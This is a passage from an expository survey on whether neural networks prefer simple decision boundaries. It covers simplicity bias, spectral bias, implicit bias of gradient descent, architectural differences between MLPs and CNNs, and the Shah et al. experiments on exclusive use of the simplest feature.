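# Do neural networks prefer simple decision boundaries? The simplicity-bias conjecture and the convolutional counterexamples

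## What it means for a network to prefer a simple decision boundary

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on simple features or functions when more complex ones would also fit the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call it well documented. The simplicity-bias conjecture is a geometric version of the idea. It holds that a network that could solve a task by separating one answer from another with either a flat surface or a curved one will end up with the flat one.

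Researchers have used the conjecture to explain why very large networks do well on new data instead of just memorising their training examples. They have also used it to explain why the same networks fail when conditions change slightly, since a simple rule may be the wrong one. As shorthand, they say a network "prefers" a rule if repeated training from different random starting points keeps producing that rule even though another would also have worked.

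### Classifiers, boundaries and training

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. With two labels, A and B, a network typically computes a single score f(x) and assigns label A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The input x is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, with three values per pixel, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the label changes, which is where f(x) = 0.

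If the score is a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, the boundary is flat, a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Data are linearly separable if a flat boundary, or linear separator, can divide the two classes without error. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so a linear rule compares the input's position along one direction with a threshold. Here, a feature is any property of the input that predicts the label, such as one coordinate or one half of an image.

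A neural network computes its score in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. These nonlinear functions let the network form curved or jagged boundaries.

The weights start random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how wrong the scores are on the training examples. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at each step.

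This procedure does not specify the shape of the boundary, and a large network can usually fit the same examples with many different boundaries. The learning method's inductive bias selects among the solutions that fit, as *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) puts it. The architecture, starting weights and update rule all contribute to this bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) treats simplicity bias as one form of inductive bias.

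### Two architectures

In a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), or fully connected network, each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Each connection has its own weight, and the architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over the image. A filter is a short list of weights for a patch of, for example, 3 by 3 pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position (weight sharing). Pooling then replaces neighbouring filter outputs with one value, such as their average, which shrinks the image and discards some information about position.

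Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that a wide enough MLP can imitate any CNN by setting unneeded weights to zero and repeating the others, so the two differ in what training finds. In one of their tasks, the label of a d-dimensional input depends on whether the first half of its coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. They prove that MLPs trained in the standard way need a number of examples that grows like d² on this task, while a fixed number is enough for a CNN.

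Their proof rests on a symmetry of MLPs. Suppose we apply the same rotation U to every training and test input. A first-layer unit that computed w·x can compute the same value from the rotated input if its weights are rotated too, because (Uw)·(Ux) = w·x. When the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every coordinate, the rotated weights Uw are exactly as likely as w, so no input direction is special at initialization.

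Gradient descent preserves the symmetry. In linear regression, with the examples as the columns of a matrix X and the labels in y, each step is w ← w − ηX(Xᵀw − y). Replacing X with UX and w with Uw multiplies the updated weights by U, at this step and every later one. Li and colleagues apply the same argument to each first-layer unit of a deep MLP. Rotating a whole dataset therefore cannot change which feature such an MLP tends to use, although a feature's shape and size can matter.

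The result depends on the symmetry, which two popular training methods, Adam and AdaGrad, break by rescaling the step for each coordinate separately. Non-Gaussian starting weights also break it. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) explains that independent weights from another symmetric distribution guarantee only that permuting coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference.

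A CNN with pooling need not treat directions alike even at the start. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. The image has three pixels. One filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ covers two pixels at a time, and pooling averages its two responses:

f(x) = ½[(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂) + (θ₁x₂ + θ₂x₃)]

Moving the input along the direction (1, −1, 1) changes the first response by θ₁ − θ₂ and the second by θ₂ − θ₁, so the score, which is their average, stays the same. This holds for any weights, so training cannot make the score sensitive to movement in this direction. Moving along (1, 2, 1) changes the score by 3(θ₁ + θ₂)/2. Averaged over random weights, the squared change in score for a step of fixed length is three times as large along (1, 2, 1) as along (−1, 0, 1).

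Now suppose class A is the image (1, −1, 1) and class B is the image (−1, 1, −1). A flat boundary separates them, but this network gives both the same score. Both images consist of the patches (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in opposite order, and pooling discards the order. The scores would still be equal with a ReLU between the filter and the pooling.

Movahedi and colleagues prove that ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer) respond equally strongly, on average over random weights, to every input direction. Their theorem covers CNNs as well as MLPs, so the sliding filter alone does not make a network prefer some directions over others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had already identified pooling as a major source of this preference. In full-sized networks, the preference weakens the response to some directions but does not eliminate it.

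### One task, two sufficient rules

To find out which boundary a network prefers, an experimenter needs a task where more than one boundary works. The following example simplifies a design from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020).

Each input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, lies between 0.1 and 1 for class A and between −1 and −0.1 for class B, so a single threshold at 0 splits the classes. The second, x₂, falls into five bands of alternating class. Values within 0.4 of −2, 0 or 2 belong to B, and values within 0.4 of −1 or 1 belong to A. Splitting the classes on x₂ takes four thresholds, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The gap between the classes is 0.2 along either coordinate, so gap width favors neither. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best possible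 accuracy on it, which is one for x₁ and four for x₂.

Either coordinate alone is enough to classify every ordinary test example correctly, so a network that ignores x₁ and one that ignores x₂ both get 100% accuracy. We can't distinguish them by testing on more examples of the same kind.

Changing one coordinate at test time can. The experimenter takes the test set and shuffles the values of x₁ among the examples, leaving x₂ and the labels in place. Each x₁ is still a perfectly normal value, but it now agrees with the label only half the time. Then the experimenter does the same with x₂. Three possible networks give three different patterns (the third relies on both coordinates equally and guesses when they conflict):

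| What the network uses | Ordinary test | x₁ shuffled | x₂ shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the threshold on x₁ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| only the bands on x₂ | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| both equally | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Shah and colleagues ran this test on an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units, using a two-coordinate dataset with seven bands instead of five. They scored how well the network ranked class A above class B, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The first row of the table shows the results: 1.00 on ordinary data, 0.51 with the simple coordinate shuffled and 1.00 with the banded coordinate shuffled.

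A variant sets one feature to zero instead of shuffling it. *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues, 2021) applies it to image channels. Zero is not always neutral, a problem that shuffling avoids. In the toy example, x₂ = 0 is in the middle of a B band, so setting x₂ to zero would supply evidence for B.

The test also needs a control, which is to train the same network on x₂ alone. A network that ignores x₂ may be unable to learn five bands, and then its reliance on x₁ is weak evidence of a preference. Shah and colleagues ran this control on their synthetic data and got 100% accuracy from the complex features once the simple one was removed. The same caution applies to apparent exceptions. The three-pixel network above would ignore a linear feature along (1, −1, 1) in favour of almost anything else, because it cannot detect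 that feature.

A dataset that several different rules solve equally well is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term in a related sense for training procedures. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that such predictors behaved very differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one aspect of behaviour, even when the predictors differed only in their random seed. The shuffling test is a stress test.

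Architecture can also affect which features a network uses. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an MLP and a CNN on 4,000 images, each showing a star or a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. A network could therefore classify the images by shape, by location or, because the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels. Both networks fitted the training images perfectly. On test images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas, the MLP's accuracy fell to 51.0%, while the CNN's stayed at 100%. The MLP had therefore used location, unlike the CNN, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image before classifying it.

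The CNN's perfect score does not prove that it recognised shapes. The sizes never changed, so counting white pixels would still have worked. The experiment also provides little evidence about simplicity, because location and pixel count can both be computed as weighted sums of pixel values, and a linear rule could use either.

### Three strengths of the conjecture

The phrase "networks prefer simple boundaries" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

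The weakest claim is that networks learn simple rules first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, propose that a network's early gains in performance come almost entirely from learning something that agrees with a linear classifier. They claim only that some linear classifier accounts for the network's success at that stage, and they add that the boundary itself may be very complicated. In the toy example, a network stopped early would act as if it had a threshold on x₁, but it might add the bands by the end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues claim separately that the network retains what the simple classifier got right.

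A stronger claim is that the finished network relies more on the simple rule than on the complex one. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines simplicity bias roughly this way, as favouring simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. The network can still make some use of x₂. If its accuracy fell to 60% with x₁ shuffled but only to 90% with x₂ shuffled, it would fit the claim well.

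The strongest claim, called extreme simplicity bias, is that the finished network uses only the simple rule and does not respond to the other features. It predicts the first row of the table, 50% and 100%. Shah and colleagues use the word "exclusively", and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) restates the claim as learning only the simplest features. Exclusive use implies greater use, so the strongest claim implies the middle one. The claim about order implies neither, because a network can begin with the threshold and finish by using both coordinates equally.

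Statements of the conjecture usually refer to neural networks in general, without naming an architecture. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that if simplicity bias fully explained the inductive bias of deep learning, any network given a linearly separable feature would build a linear boundary on it and ignore the harder feature. As a universal law, the conjecture would be refuted by a single network that learned the complex rule from several random starts even though the simple rule would have solved the task. It survives such a case if it only describes a tendency, but then the question is how often these exceptions occur in the networks and data that people actually use. One constructed case, like the one in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found CNNs choosing a complex rule over a linear one, cannot settle that.

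## 2017 to 2019: the conjecture is formed

Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups reported that neural networks favour simple solutions. They meant different things by "simple", and most described either the order in which a network learns or the functions it computes before training. Later authors cited these results together as support for a single claim about the decision boundary of a trained network.

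### Patterns before noise

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown that standard networks can fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random. A network with that much capacity could also memorise each example separately in real data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks do this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained MLPs on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CNNs on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). In some runs they replaced the labels with random ones, or the images with noise.

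In one test, they trained an MLP 100 times from different random starts, for one pass through the data each time. On real digits, the network got many examples right in almost every run and others wrong in almost every run. This suggests that the easy examples share patterns that the network learns quickly. Noise images differed in difficulty no more than would be expected by chance.

To measure complexity, Arpit and colleagues counted critical samples. An image is a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255 can change the predicted class. If many images are critical, the decision boundary passes close to much of the data. The share of critical samples rose during training and was much higher for CNNs trained on noise than for those trained on real photographs. When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network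 had fitted most of its training set, then fell while the share of critical samples climbed steeply.

So the networks learned the shared patterns first and the noise later. But no simple rule fits random labels, so they had no simple alternative for the noise. The experiment is evidence about the order in which networks learn, but not about which rule a network would keep if two rules each fit the data.

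### Random weights and short descriptions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the bias before any training. They used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 2⁷ = 128 different input patterns, so we can write any function the network computes as a string of 128 bits, one for each pattern. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them.

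They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which gives about 1% for the most common one. Extrapolated to all 2¹²⁸ functions, this formula implies probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can directly show a range of only about ten orders of magnitude.

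The common functions had short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured description length mainly by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings that repeat themselves and therefore compress well. They compared the results with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound means that no single complex function is likely, but a random network could still be more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one, because complex functions are exponentially more numerous than simple ones.

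A function with a short description does not necessarily have a flat boundary. The rule "is the number of ones odd?" takes one line to state, but flipping any single input changes the answer, so the boundary has to separate every input pattern from all of its neighbours. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for a function and its sensitivity to changed inputs. All of them correlated with probability, although they gave different results for particular functions. For a four-layer CNN labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the probability of a labelling correlated strongly with the share of critical samples, a measure introduced by Arpit and colleagues.

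To extend the argument to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD is about equally likely to reach any set of weights that fits the training data. Researchers were still testing this assumption in 2026. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two studies with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that such networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and found that, in many models, typical weights that fit the data did about as well as those found by SGD, or better.

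Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and estimated how well a typical set of weights does among all those that fit the training data. On MNIST, their base network gave these results:

| Training images | Typical random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
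|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed in most of their other comparisons, though not at every step. Gradient descent was still well ahead at 600 images, so on this evidence the architecture explains part of the result and training adds to it. These figures measure accuracy on new images, so they are only indirect evidence about complexity. Pakman and colleagues also report that Mingard and colleagues (2025) confirmed the basic finding about random networks, that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity grows. Changing the random weights so that networks behave chaotically weakened this bias and made the networks generalise worse.

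### Low frequencies first

A function has low frequency if its value changes slowly as the input moves, and high frequency if it oscillates rapidly. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves:

λ(z) = Σ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

The frequencies kᵢ were 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, and the network was trained on 200 evenly spaced values of z between 0 and 1. It fitted the lowest frequencies first and the highest last. The order stayed the same when the amplitudes Aᵢ rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, even though the high frequencies then contributed far more to the error. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones.

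Rahaman and colleagues offered a partial explanation. For a ReLU network, the part of the error at frequency k changes during training at a rate of at most order k^(−Δ), where Δ lies between 1 and the number of input dimensions. The maximum rate at which gradient descent can correct an error therefore falls as the error's frequency rises.

They tested the effect on MNIST by adding a ripple, sin(k‖x‖), to the labels for two classes of digit. A low-frequency ripple made the network worse on held-out digits with clean labels, because the network learned the ripple along with the digits. With a high-frequency ripple, the held-out error dipped early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the ripple. Making the high-frequency ripple stronger had little effect on the network's best held-out score.

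Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, gave stronger theoretical support for this in very wide networks. They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output at another. They proved that training splits into separate components, given by the kernel's eigenfunctions, and that each component converges at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components (the lower-degree spherical harmonics) are easier to learn.

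Low frequency is closer to geometric simplicity than description length is. In the two-coordinate example above, a score that switches sign across five bands has to oscillate, while a threshold doesn't. Still, a slowly varying score can have a curved boundary. For example, the score 1 − x₁² − x₂² changes gently near the origin, and its boundary is a circle. Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more intricately shaped surface within the input space.

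Researchers still use frequency to measure simplicity bias, but the term's meaning has shifted. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, it refers to patterns within an image rather than how fast a model's output changes. The paper examines CLIP models, which match images with text, and divides each model's sensitivity to coarse image content by its sensitivity to fine detail. After further training on a classification task, this ratio was 1.59 for a model built on ResNet-50, a CNN with skip connections, and 3.18 for one built on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. No single strength of the bias was best, because a stronger bias was associated with better accuracy on data unlike the training set but worse resistance to images altered to cause errors.

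### Linear rules first

The work closest to the geometric conjecture is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who asked how much of a network's performance early in training a linear classifier could explain. They used mutual information to measure this rather than counting how often the two agree, because any two fairly accurate classifiers agree on most examples.

Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about Y. For two equally common classes it is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect classifier. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is the number of bits F still reveals to someone who already knows L. Nakkiran and colleagues define the performance correlation as the difference:

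μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Suppose the network and the linear classifier are each 80% accurate, so that I(F;Y) is 0.28 bits. If they make exactly the same mistakes, F adds no information about Y beyond what L provides, so μ is also 0.28 bits and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's performance. If their mistakes are independent, F adds 0.18 bits, which leaves μ at about 0.10. The linear classifier then accounts for only about a third of the network's performance, even though the two agree on 68% of examples.

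Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four two-class tasks using plain SGD, with ten random starts for each. They used a CNN with four convolutional layers for the image tasks and an MLP for the fourth task, where the true boundary is a flat surface in 100 dimensions with a sine-wave ripple added. They computed the share μ(F;L)/I(F;Y) when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. For comparison, they replaced the linear classifier with an equally accurate one that makes random mistakes.

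| Task | Accuracy of best linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Rippled flat surface | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text lists 0.80 and 0.31 for the third task, which is probably a mistake, since a classifier that is only 58% accurate and makes random errors can explain very little.

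The linear classifier explains much more than the comparison classifier in every row, though the gap is smallest on MNIST. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on the task in the third row, so Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by training it to imitate the network at that same moment, which favours a high score. The linear phase also covers only a small part of what a network eventually learns on this task, since an 18-layer CNN exceeded 90% accuracy and the best linear classifier reached 58%.

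Nakkiran and colleagues then replaced the linear rules with smaller CNNs of two, four and six layers as the "simple" classifiers on the same task. These accounted for 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of the large network's performance at the matching stages, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for random-error classifiers. The phases were less distinct than in the linear case. They suggested that the number of layers might be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

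### What the network retains

After the first phase, μ levelled off near I(L;Y), the linear classifier's performance, and stayed there even when the network went on to fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues based their claim about retention on this result.

They also proved a version of the claim for a linear model. In their setup, the first coordinate gives the correct label except in a fraction p of cases, and each example also has a non-zero entry in one of a very large number of other coordinates. A classifier can memorise the training set through those other coordinates. If SGD starts close enough to the rule that uses the first coordinate, it ends with perfect training accuracy and still gets a fraction 1 − p of new examples right, as the simple rule would. New examples rarely share one of those other coordinates with the training examples, so memorising them does little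 harm. The starting point also mattered in a separate experiment, where they first trained a small MLP to fit randomly labelled points along with the real data. Further training let it fit the training set but did not improve its accuracy on new data.

A plateau in μ shows that the network has kept the linear classifier's performance, but not necessarily its rule. This is because μ also equals I(L;Y) − I(L;Y|F), so it levels off at I(L;Y) whenever the linear classifier adds no information about Y beyond the network's output, as when the network is always right. In the two-coordinate example, a network that relied only on the bands of x₂ would therefore score as having fully retained the threshold on x₁. The shuffling test can distinguish this network from one that uses the threshold.

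Later work on the statistics of training data shows that the rule itself can change. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes networks that at first perform about as well as networks trained only on a simplified imitation of the data. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones. Some of the test images matched a class only in its average pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels. In another test, they edited real images so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched that of a different class.

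Early in training, the networks classified the artificial images well. They also assigned the edited images to the new class, most often at around 500 training steps. Both effects faded as training continued and the networks came to rely on more complicated statistics. Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which first got better and then worse at predicting text generated from the frequencies of single tokens (the word fragments these models read) and token pairs. With more training, the models improved again as they learned to infer these frequencies from the input text.

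### Did anyone claim that networks always choose a flat boundary?

When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues presented their counterexample in 2021, they cited Nakkiran and colleagues for the suggestion that networks "will always prefer to separate a dataset linearly rather than non-linearly", and Rahaman and colleagues for the more general preference for simple solutions.

Nakkiran and colleagues had not claimed this. They limited their two claims to "natural settings", meaning the architectures, starting weights and data that people use in practice. They also warned that the boundary itself may be complicated, and illustrated this by training a small MLP on points spread essentially along a line, labelled by a linear rule with 10% of the labels wrong. Within a few hundred steps, the network's boundary was strongly curved in regions away from the training points, although its answers on the data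 still agreed closely with those of a linear classifier.

Their experiments also never included a task that either of two rules could solve on its own. The best linear classifier reached between 58% and 87% accuracy in all four tasks, so the networks had to learn something nonlinear to do better. The researchers left the meaning of "complexity" open and added that it might depend on the architecture. In 2020, Shah and colleagues defined it as the number of linear pieces, and some definitions since 2023 use the number of units a particular architecture needs.

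The stronger reading probably arose from a simple argument. If a network first learns a linear rule that solves the task, the loss is then close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and little pushes the network to learn anything else. But this argument works only if the network can learn the available linear rule quickly, and whether a CNN can do so depends on the rule.

### Which flat boundary?

Even a purely linear model has to choose, because many flat boundaries can separate the same data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which one gradient descent finds. They considered a linear classifier with weights w, no offset, and the logistic loss commonly used for classification. On separable data this loss can always fall further if the weights grow, so the weights never settle. Their direction does. Soudry and colleagues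 proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the solution of this problem, with labels yₙ equal to +1 or −1:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yₙ(w·xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training example

This is the maximum-margin separator, the flat boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. It emerges because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score improves. As the weights grow, only the examples closest to the boundary determine its direction.

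The result holds from any starting point with a small enough step size, but convergence is slow. For almost every dataset the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the error left after a thousand steps can mean training for a million. Soudry and colleagues also point out that other training methods, such as Adam, lead to a different bias.

The architecture can also change which solution training finds. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied networks with no ReLU or other nonlinearity, which compute a weighted sum β·x however many layers they have. Their convolutional networks used filters as wide as the whole input, which wrapped around at the edges, followed by a fully connected output layer. Both these and fully connected networks can produce every possible β, so any difference in the β they learn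 comes from training.

They proved that the fully connected networks approach the maximum-margin separator at any depth. The convolutional ones are biased toward separators that are sparse in frequency, meaning that they combine few waves. Let β̂ be the Fourier coefficients of the weights β, which describe the weights as a sum of waves across the input. A two-layer convolutional network approaches the separator that meets the same margin constraints with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|β̂ⱼ|.

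The reason is that gradient descent favours solutions whose layer weights have a small sum of squares. In a two-layer convolutional network, each coefficient of β̂ is the product of one Fourier coefficient from each layer. If two numbers have a product of size c, the sum of their squares is smallest when each has size √c, which gives 2c. Adding these minimums over all frequencies gives 2Σ|β̂ⱼ|. For a fully connected network, the corresponding minimum depends only on the Euclidean length of β.

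One separator for a four-pixel input has Fourier coefficients (1.2, 0, 0, 0), and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In pixel space, the first separator weights all four pixels equally at 0.6, and the second uses only the first pixel, with weight 1. If class A contains only the image (1, 2/9, 2/9, 2/9) and class B contains only its negative, both separators meet the margin constraint exactly.

| Separator | Square root of sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
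|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0, 0, 0): all pixels equally | 1.2 | **1.2** |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5): first pixel only | **1.0** | 2.0 |

The fully connected criterion ranks the one-pixel rule above the all-pixel rule, and the convolutional criterion reverses that order. The all-pixel rule is the best possible on this dataset by the convolutional criterion. The best by the fully connected criterion is a third rule, whose weight vector is proportional to the class A image and has length 0.93. All three boundaries are flat, so counting bends or linear pieces cannot explain the choice between them.

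The proofs assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. For a convolutional network with L layers, the penalty becomes (Σ|β̂ⱼ|^(2/L))^(L/2), which favours sparsity more strongly as depth increases. Beyond two layers, Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that training reaches a stationary point of the corresponding minimisation problem, which may not be the best solution. Ordinary CNNs differ in having narrow filters, ReLUs and pooling, and Gunasekar and colleagues expected them to have a related bias, but not exactly the same one.

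*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) shows that architecture affects the course of training as well as its limit. In its experiments, fully connected and convolutional linear networks started with the same overall coefficients β, and so with the same function. Gradient descent on the same data then took them along different paths.

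## 2020: networks found to use only the simplest feature

In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks on tasks that either a simple rule or a complex one could solve alone, which earlier experiments had not done. When training began from random weights and one feature was simpler than the rest, the network relied almost entirely on that feature, and its score barely changed when the others did.

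Shah and colleagues wanted to explain why a tiny, well-chosen change to an image can flip a real network's answer. Linear models trained by gradient descent approach the maximum-margin separator, which should tolerate small changes to the input. The researchers suspected that the linear theory left out something important, because real data offer several features of different complexity. For example, a network could tell white swans from bears by colour, which is simple but fails on polar bears, or by shape, which takes a more complicated rule but works for almost every image.

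### Datasets with a known simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built their synthetic inputs from three kinds of coordinate, which they call blocks. They ranked the blocks by simplicity, measured as before by the number of linear pieces the decision boundary needs.

| Block | Where the two classes lie | Pieces needed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One class from 0.1 to 1, the other from −1 to −0.1 | 1 | 100% |
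| Noisy linear | As above, except that a fraction p of examples lie at random between −0.1 and 0.1 | 1 | 1 − p/2 |
| k-slab | k separate bands of alternating class | k − 1 | 100% |

On the noisy points a threshold can only guess, and half of its guesses are right, which gives the p/2.

Each dataset combines 50 of these coordinates, which are independent of one another once the label is fixed:

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other 49 coordinates |
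|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | One linear coordinate | 5-slabs |
| MS-(5,7) | One 5-slab | 7-slabs |
| Noisy LMS-7 | One noisy linear coordinate, right 95% of the time | 7-slabs |

In MS-(5,7), the classes can't be separated by a linear rule on any single coordinate, so the dataset tests whether networks' preference for simple features extends beyond linear ones. If networks still choose the 5-slab, they favour the simpler of two nonlinear features. Every gap is 0.2 wide, as in the toy example.

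Before training, Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to the inputs, so the simple feature lay along an arbitrary direction in the 50-dimensional space. This makes no difference to an MLP trained by plain gradient descent, but it could affect a CNN, which may respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Because a random direction is a mixture of strong and weak ones, the simple feature was unlikely to lie where a CNN responds weakly. Later researchers put it there and found CNNs that did not use only the simplest feature.

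Each image in the fourth dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, has a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. Every image in one class pairs a 0 with an automobile, and every image in the other pairs a 1 with a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear block and the photograph to the slabs. Shah and colleagues did not count linear pieces here, so the judgment that the digit is simpler rests on intuition.

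### Testing for exclusive use

Shah and colleagues used the shuffling test described earlier, which they call randomising a feature. They applied it first to the simplest feature, S, and then to all the others together, Sᶜ.

They compared accuracy, AUC (a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) and the distributions of the network's scores before and after randomising. They included the distributions because accuracy and AUC can miss weak reliance on a feature. Suppose a network computes x₁ + 0.05g, where x₁ is a linear block and g is +1 or −1 depending on the band of a slab coordinate. Since x₁ is always at least 0.1 from zero, randomising the slab cannot change the predicted class. Accuracy and AUC stay perfect, but half of the scores shift by 0.1.

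If a network uses only S, randomising Sᶜ must therefore leave its scores essentially unchanged. Randomising S should keep the overall distribution of scores the same but make them independent of the class.

### Why the linear coordinate wins

Shah and colleagues proved that one kind of network behaves this way on a stripped-down dataset called LSN (linear, slab and noise). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε is a separate coin flip with the same two values. Each example is then

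x₁ = y, x₂ = ε(y + 1)/2, and x₃, …, x_d = Gaussian noise

The slab coordinate x₂ is 0 for class −1 and either 1 or −1 for class +1. Either x₁ or x₂ alone determines the label.

The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the first-layer weights wⱼ. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which reaches zero once the score is on the correct side by at least 1. The theorem makes these further assumptions:

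- The number of training examples is at least of order d² and at most polynomial in d.
- The dimension d exceeds a multiple of √k log k.
- The starting weights are Gaussian with the small variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- Training takes a constant number of steps on large batches, with a step size η of order 1/√(log d).

With high probability, the network then classifies almost all new examples correctly, and its weights satisfy

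linear: |w₁ⱼ| = (2/√k)(1 − c/√(log d)) + O(1/(√(dk) log d))

slab: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d))

noise: ‖(w₃ⱼ, …, w_dⱼ)‖ = O(1/(√k log d))

Here c is a constant, and O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The weight on the slab coordinate hardly changes from its starting size, and the weight on the linear coordinate ends up roughly √d times larger than it.

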